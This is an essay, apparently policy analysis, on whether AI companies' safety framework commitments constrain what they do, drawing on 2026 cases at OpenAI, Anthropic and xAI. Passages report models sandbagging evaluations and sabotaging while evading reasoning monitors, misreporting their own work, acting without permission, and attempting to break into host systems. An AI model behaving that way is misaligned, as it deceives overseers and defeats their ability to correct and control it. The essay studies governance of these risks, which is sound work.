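OpenAI had some discretion to rate Astra lower. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system, gave it the source code, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could take control of a computer through a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

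One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company determined to avoid the rating could have used those results to argue against it.

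In February, OpenAI had read an unclear clause in its own favour, but this time it accepted the stricter rating. It may have done so partly because the rating now had fewer drawbacks, since OpenAI announced that its safeguards were good enough on the same day it made the rating official. A lenient reading would also have been hard to defend after the events of July. Anthropic behaved similarly in 2025, when it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model needed them.

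The tests became outdated much faster than the definition. OpenAI retired the two sets of questions it had used to assess "High" hacking ability, the level below Critical, because models scored too high on them. Astra then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a newer test in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of that score probably came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled.

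OpenAI kept test scores out of the definition in its 2025 framework, so staff could build a new test set of 20 recently disclosed flaws without amending the policy. If the framework had specified "90 percent on ExploitBench", OpenAI would have had to correct the number or ignore it. This supports the critics of early precision, but only on tests, because a fairly detailed description of a dangerous ability lasted from 2023 until a model had that ability.

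### How good did the safeguards have to be?

Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it when they select that safeguard. OpenAI therefore sets the numbers for each release, after it knows a good deal about the model. The framework has no threshold like xAI's 1 in 20.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and account monitoring in place for requests that got past the model. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model was reliable everywhere.

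OpenAI monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but this safeguard was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught.

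A fixed rule that monitors must catch, say, 95 percent of such attempts might have delayed the launch. Without one, OpenAI could weigh the weakness against the model's better behaviour in other tests. That may have been the right judgment, since monitoring matters less when a model is less inclined to cause harm. But readers had no published standard to check it against.

The people who make these judgments matter more when the standard is open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a team in this role. The Financial Times had written that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

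### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

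OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. Cancelling the launch was a real sacrifice, although OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and was already working on stronger models.

According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The Preparedness Framework doesn't set that bar, and it has no pass mark for honesty. It does mention deception several times, and one argument it suggests for a model's safety is that the model shows very few signs of deceiving people. A less honest model would weaken that argument, but OpenAI could have tried to rely on monitoring instead.

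OpenAI most likely applied an internal standard that it had not published, based at least partly on comparison with the previous model. It may have written the standard down for its staff. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before continuing a major training run. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

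If OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders would have struggled to show that it had broken a promise. They also can't tell whether OpenAI will hold the next model to the same standard. A simple public rule would help, such as "We will not release a model that is significantly less honest than the one it replaces, measured on the same tests." Under that rule, xAI would have had to explain why Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4, or show that the difference was too small to matter. xAI did not have to do either under its exact limit of one half.

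### Did precise wording go with costly action?

| Case | Wording | Known cost to the company | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's limit on lying | Exact score | None for Grok 4 or Grok 4.1 | Added in the first full version |
| Google DeepMind's testing interval | Exact figures | Regular testing | Replaced within nine months |
| OpenAI's Critical hacking threshold | Detailed description, no score | Delayed work and extra monitoring | Almost none since 2023 |
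| OpenAI's bar for GPT-6.1 Astra | Unpublished | A cancelled release | OpenAI is writing new guidelines |

The most exact clauses came with little sacrifice, and one of them was soon removed. The two decisions that required larger sacrifices followed a description without a score and a standard that OpenAI hadn't published. This weakens the case for treating numbers as a sign of seriousness. It doesn't show that vague promises work better, because companies may prefer to publish numbers they expect to meet.

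The Critical threshold still gives the first view some support. OpenAI had named the ability and the response sixteen months in advance, so it could not easily treat its test results as routine. Journalists could report what the framework required, and readers could compare "slow" with "halt". The details of testing give more support to the second view, because both OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon abandoned measures there.

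Four companies are too few to separate the effects of wording from those of their other differences. METR notes that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk, so similar wording may not have similar effects. OpenAI also made both of its sacrifices within about two months of each other, after the same security disaster, and a company alarmed by that disaster might have made them under any framework, or without one.

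California's SB 53 is another possible cause, since a company worried about state enforcement might follow a clause it would have ignored in 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, as Anthropic had done, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI had good reason to publicise a model it held back, and in November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Companies have less reason to announce that they read a clause leniently and launched on time, and an outside group, rather than OpenAI, raised the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

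## How can a reader tell whether a specific commitment constrains anything?

xAI's limit on lying and OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking are both fairly specific, but only OpenAI's seems to have changed what the company did. Seven questions help to tell such clauses apart. Anyone can answer three of them from the text alone: what event would breach the clause, who decides whether it has happened, and what it takes to change the wording. The rest need some history: whether the company changed the clause before or after it began to matter, in which direction, whether it published a reason, and whether the clause ever cost it anything.

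### What the text shows

Nobody can catch a company breaking a commitment without knowing what would count as a breach. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026, vary a lot in how clearly they define one. By December 15, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. If it hasn't published one by then, it has missed the goal. By January 15, it will publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it would miss this goal only by publishing neither. By July 2027, it aims to make a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list, which could mean 60 percent or 90 percent.

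A clear breach matters less if the company can deny that it happened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still leaves judgment calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for the company. Mowshowitz complained that under v3.0, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

Anthropic shares this power more widely in one clause. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is. That judgment can oblige the company to get a full outside review, so the trust can trigger a review even if both executives object.

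### How hard is it to change the text?

Anthropic formally needs little more than a board vote to change its policy, but Karnofsky's experience suggests that the process can be much harder. He started pushing for v3.0 in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. He called the work very long and effortful, and said that "we can revise anytime" was not remotely accurate.

But Anthropic made smaller changes much faster than the full rewrite, which took a year. It published v2.1 and v2.2 while Karnofsky was working on the rewrite, and it published the four versions after v3.0 at intervals of 27 to 43 days. A company that wants to get past a requirement before a launch usually needs only a smaller change, such as redefining a threshold, which took Anthropic weeks.

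The year-long rewrite is also hard to interpret. Resistance from colleagues probably took up some of that time, but Karnofsky's team also had to design the Risk Reports and ask people across the company which Roadmap goals they could achieve. The delay didn't keep the pause commitment in place. A slow process protects a rule from a hasty decision during a launch week, but not from leaders who still want the change a year later.

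Karnofsky wants policies to be somewhat hard to change, though less hard than he found them to be. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change any policy for any reason. A board can't easily write a procedure that separates good reasons from bad ones, because it has to hear the reasons before it can judge them. Publishing a proposed change a month before the vote would at least let outsiders judge the reasons too.

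### Correction or retreat?

A commitment starts to constrain a company when it is about to require something the company would rather not do. Anthropic postponed its May 2026 milestone for extreme security ten days before it was due, though it set a new date at the same time.

Anthropic handled its goal on Claude's constitution, the published principles for the model, less well than the goal it postponed. The constitution goal was due on October 1, but Anthropic retired it on October 19 and admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. A reader can trust the postponement more because Anthropic announced it before the deadline and set a new date that outsiders can hold it to.

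A reader can easily miss whether a change tightens or loosens a commitment. In July, Anthropic said it had "clarified" a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days. The 90 days used to start when the company changed the constitution internally. They now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. The new rule is sensible, since the public has less need to see a draft that never shapes a working model, but it gives the company more time.

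A run of changes in one direction is more informative than any single change. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, six in a row would all loosen it about once in 64 times. That assumption may be unfair to a company that deliberately set its early thresholds too low as a precaution, because its honest corrections would mostly loosen them. The company could avoid suspicion by saying at the start which thresholds it had set cautiously.

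When a company explains why it changed a commitment, outsiders can check that reason against later events. Williams and Freund noticed that v3.0 dropped any mention of radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks without explanation. They guessed that Anthropic no longer expected these risks to be catastrophic, though it still covers them in its separate compliance framework. Within seven months of the change, OpenAI had rated a model Critical for its hacking ability, but readers couldn't check Anthropic's reasoning against that rating because Anthropic hadn't published any.

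A company can have a valid reason for correcting a test score and still be selective about which scores it checks. Suppose a company holds back any model that scores above 60 on a test, and its new model scores 63. Staff find that several questions gave away their own answers, and without those questions the score falls to 58. This correction is right. But if staff look for faults only when a model scores too high, they will find only the errors that block a launch. A company correcting its test in good faith would also investigate a score of 57, in case a broken tool had made the model look weaker than it is.

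A change to a commitment looks like a correction if the company made it early, justified it by a flaw that would have mattered whatever the latest model scored, and replaced the clause with something that addresses the same danger. If the company made the change just before the clause would have applied, and the only thing that had changed was how hard it was to comply, it looks like a retreat. Some changes are both, as Anthropic's narrowing of its insider rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 may have been.

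### Did it ever cost anything?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because the clause itself must have required whatever the company gave up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called November's six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work. No clause in the policy clearly required the delay or the staff moves.

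The delay may not have hurt Anthropic overall, either. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the delay still took six weeks off Anthropic's lead over competitors. But if a company gains from being seen to slow down, slowing down is weaker evidence that it would accept a loss.

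Karnofsky gives a better example of a burden the policy created. He believes researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons, largely because the policy put pressure on Anthropic to resist jailbreaks. The company then had to build the filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and persuade partners who sell access to Claude to run them too. He isn't sure the goal deserved all that effort, which makes his claim that the policy changed priorities more believable.

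A clause may constrain a developer even if the developer has not visibly given anything up to follow it. The developer may never have wanted to do what the clause forbids, or it may have held back because of the clause. Staff can sometimes tell which is true, but outsiders seldom can.

### Three of Anthropic's clauses

The table applies the questions to the 50 percent pass mark for autonomy in v1.0, the affirmative case in v2.0, and a Roadmap goal due on January 1, 2027. The goal is for Anthropic to log its critical development work and monitor it with AI, as described earlier, which the company calls "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state".

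| Question | 50% pass mark | Affirmative case | "Eyes on everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would breach it? | A model passes three of five tasks and Anthropic carries on as before | Anthropic releases a model without a written case; a weak case is harder to call a breach | Critical work goes unrecorded after the deadline, though "critical" is open |
| Who decides? | Anthropic's testers, by counting | Two executives | Anthropic |
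| What does changing it take? | A board vote | A board vote | An edit to the Roadmap, with an entry in its public log |
| When did it change? | Before any published result reached it | After the case had become hard to make | No logged change so far |
| In which direction? | Looser | Looser | – |
| Was there a reason? | Yes, without evidence | Yes, at length | – |
| Known cost | Running the tests | ASL-3 safeguards, adopted before Anthropic was sure it needed them | Not yet clear |

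The pass mark does best on the questions about the text, but no published result ever triggered it. The affirmative case is much vaguer, yet it led to the most expensive safeguards Anthropic has adopted under its policy. The outcomes differed because inconclusive tests left a model at the lower level of protection under v1.0 but counted against it under v2.0. The v2.0 rule is why Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in May 2025.

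A reader can check what a clause requires the company to do when it doesn't know whether the clause's condition has been met. This default matters most for dangers that are hard to measure, and a company can state it exactly even if it can't define the danger.

The default works only if the people making the case are willing to admit when they can't make it. Two executives could have approved a poor argument in 2025, and outsiders would have struggled to prove them wrong. The same clause constrained Anthropic less with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company placed below the AI research threshold on an admittedly subjective judgment. Since v3.0, Anthropic has only had to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold.

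The outcome of the Roadmap goal is still undecided. In v3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to "achieve" the eyes-on-everything state once it meets the AI research threshold, which it declared met on November 10. The Roadmap's goal is only to be "moving toward" that state by January. A company that had recorded half of its critical work could claim success under the Roadmap but not under the policy. All full-time employees can read the unredacted Roadmap, so they are better placed than outsiders to object if Anthropic grades itself generously.

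### How outside graders treat specificity

Several groups have tried to score whole frameworks. In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed one of the earliest schemes in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Graders would mark each framework from A to F on seven criteria, guided by 21 more detailed indicators. The criteria cover whether the framework would reduce risk if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. Clear wording counts mainly towards transparency, one of the seven criteria. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested gathering marks by survey, audit, or the Delphi method, in which experts revise their marks after seeing what the others thought.

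A year later, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave specificity more weight. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Most companies lost marks for having no numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

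The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their written commitments. Its panel of independent experts gives letter grades in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. METR's comparison from the same period records which elements each framework contains but gives no scores, so a vague clause and an exact one can both count as present.

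In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues used a method closer to the questions above. They classified practices by whether the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows them. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

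A year later, OpenAI accepted the Critical rating for Astra and delayed parts of its development. Coggins and colleagues were describing what the framework guaranteed, not predicting OpenAI's behavior, so this doesn't refute them. But it shows how little one can learn from the text about what a company will do next. None of these graders could have scored a clause in advance on whether the company would rewrite it when complying became difficult.

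### Karnofsky's case for judging conduct

Karnofsky used to hope that companies would compete to write better policies, which would then improve their behaviour. He now expects the good behaviour to come first, at some companies whose employees take the policy seriously and do more than its text requires. He thinks competitors will then feel pressure to match what they can see. He concedes that nothing in v3.0 forces Anthropic to write a good Risk Report. He would rather have outsiders compare companies' actual reports and roadmaps than their promises to produce them.

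The November delay is consistent with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to pass, and said the company hoped "to formalize" these actions over time. A grader who read only the policy would have missed the actions.

Outsiders, however, learn about a company's conduct mostly from the company. Zinner reports that METR, which read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, thought the public version understated how much AI research had sped up. Readers comparing two companies' public reports could not have known this. Past conduct is also a poor guide to what a company will do when keeping a commitment requires a greater sacrifice than ever before, and many people want commitments for that situation.

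A report can become a kind of commitment. Under v3.4, once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. Karnofsky saw something similar after the company published its first report on the ASL-3 safeguards. When colleagues proposed loosening something, others often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Because the company was describing safeguards that already existed, it didn't have to predict anything.

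### Designs between an exact rule and an open promise

A commitment can specify a procedure exactly without limiting what the company decides. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic issues its Risk Reports on schedule, but the schedule gives them no basis for objecting to a report's conclusions. A company bound only by this kind of commitment has to report on its risks, but it can still continue its work.

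Another option is to write detailed safeguards only for the next level of capability. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to set requirements for two levels beyond its current models and now does so for one. The company will make fewer bad guesses this way, but it may reach the next level before it has written the rules for the one after, as OpenAI did when it had to finish its Critical standard while Astra waited. A deadline for writing those rules would reduce this risk, but Anthropic abandoned such a deadline in 2025.

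Provisional numbers with fixed review dates prevent conveniently timed changes better than the Roadmap does. Anthropic has updated the Roadmap on six dates of its own choosing since April. If it could change a goal only in January and July, it couldn't have moved the May milestone ten days before it was due. It would have had to either keep staff on work it considered less urgent or miss the milestone openly. Missing it with a good explanation might have been acceptable, since the company describes these goals as ambitious.

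In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators start with broad principles while the risks are poorly understood, watch closely how companies apply them, and add more specific rules as practice matures. For example, a regulator might begin by requiring "effective protection against jailbreaks". After seeing which protections worked at ten companies, it could require those.

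Anthropic did something like this with ASL-3 when it moved from specifying required results to listing measures it had built and used. It also hopes that its recommendations to the industry will become "increasingly specific over time". But Schuett and colleagues' approach depends on a regulator that can see several companies and insist on the stricter rule, whereas a company that supervises itself can keep the principle without ever adopting such a rule.

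The remaining option is to leave the judgment open and have an outsider review it. Anthropic's arrangements with METR changed quickly during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the reviews of AI research in November, METR saw far more private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

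The full external review in v3.4 would go further. Anthropic could withhold only what the law or its legal rights required, and would ask the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers could have no financial interest in the company, and the trust would have to approve them. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic had delayed requiring such reviews because it had little experience of them and suitable reviewers were hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations, or might donate to them.

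It is unclear whether this requirement now applies. The requirement covers significantly redacted reports on models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold, and in November the company declared the threshold met overall but not by Claude Mythos 5.2. If its next Risk Report covers only models like that one and leaves out important evidence, Anthropic could argue that no full review is necessary. A critic could reply that the company has already declared the threshold met. Zinner found that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its declaration. One sentence in the policy could settle the question before the next report is due.
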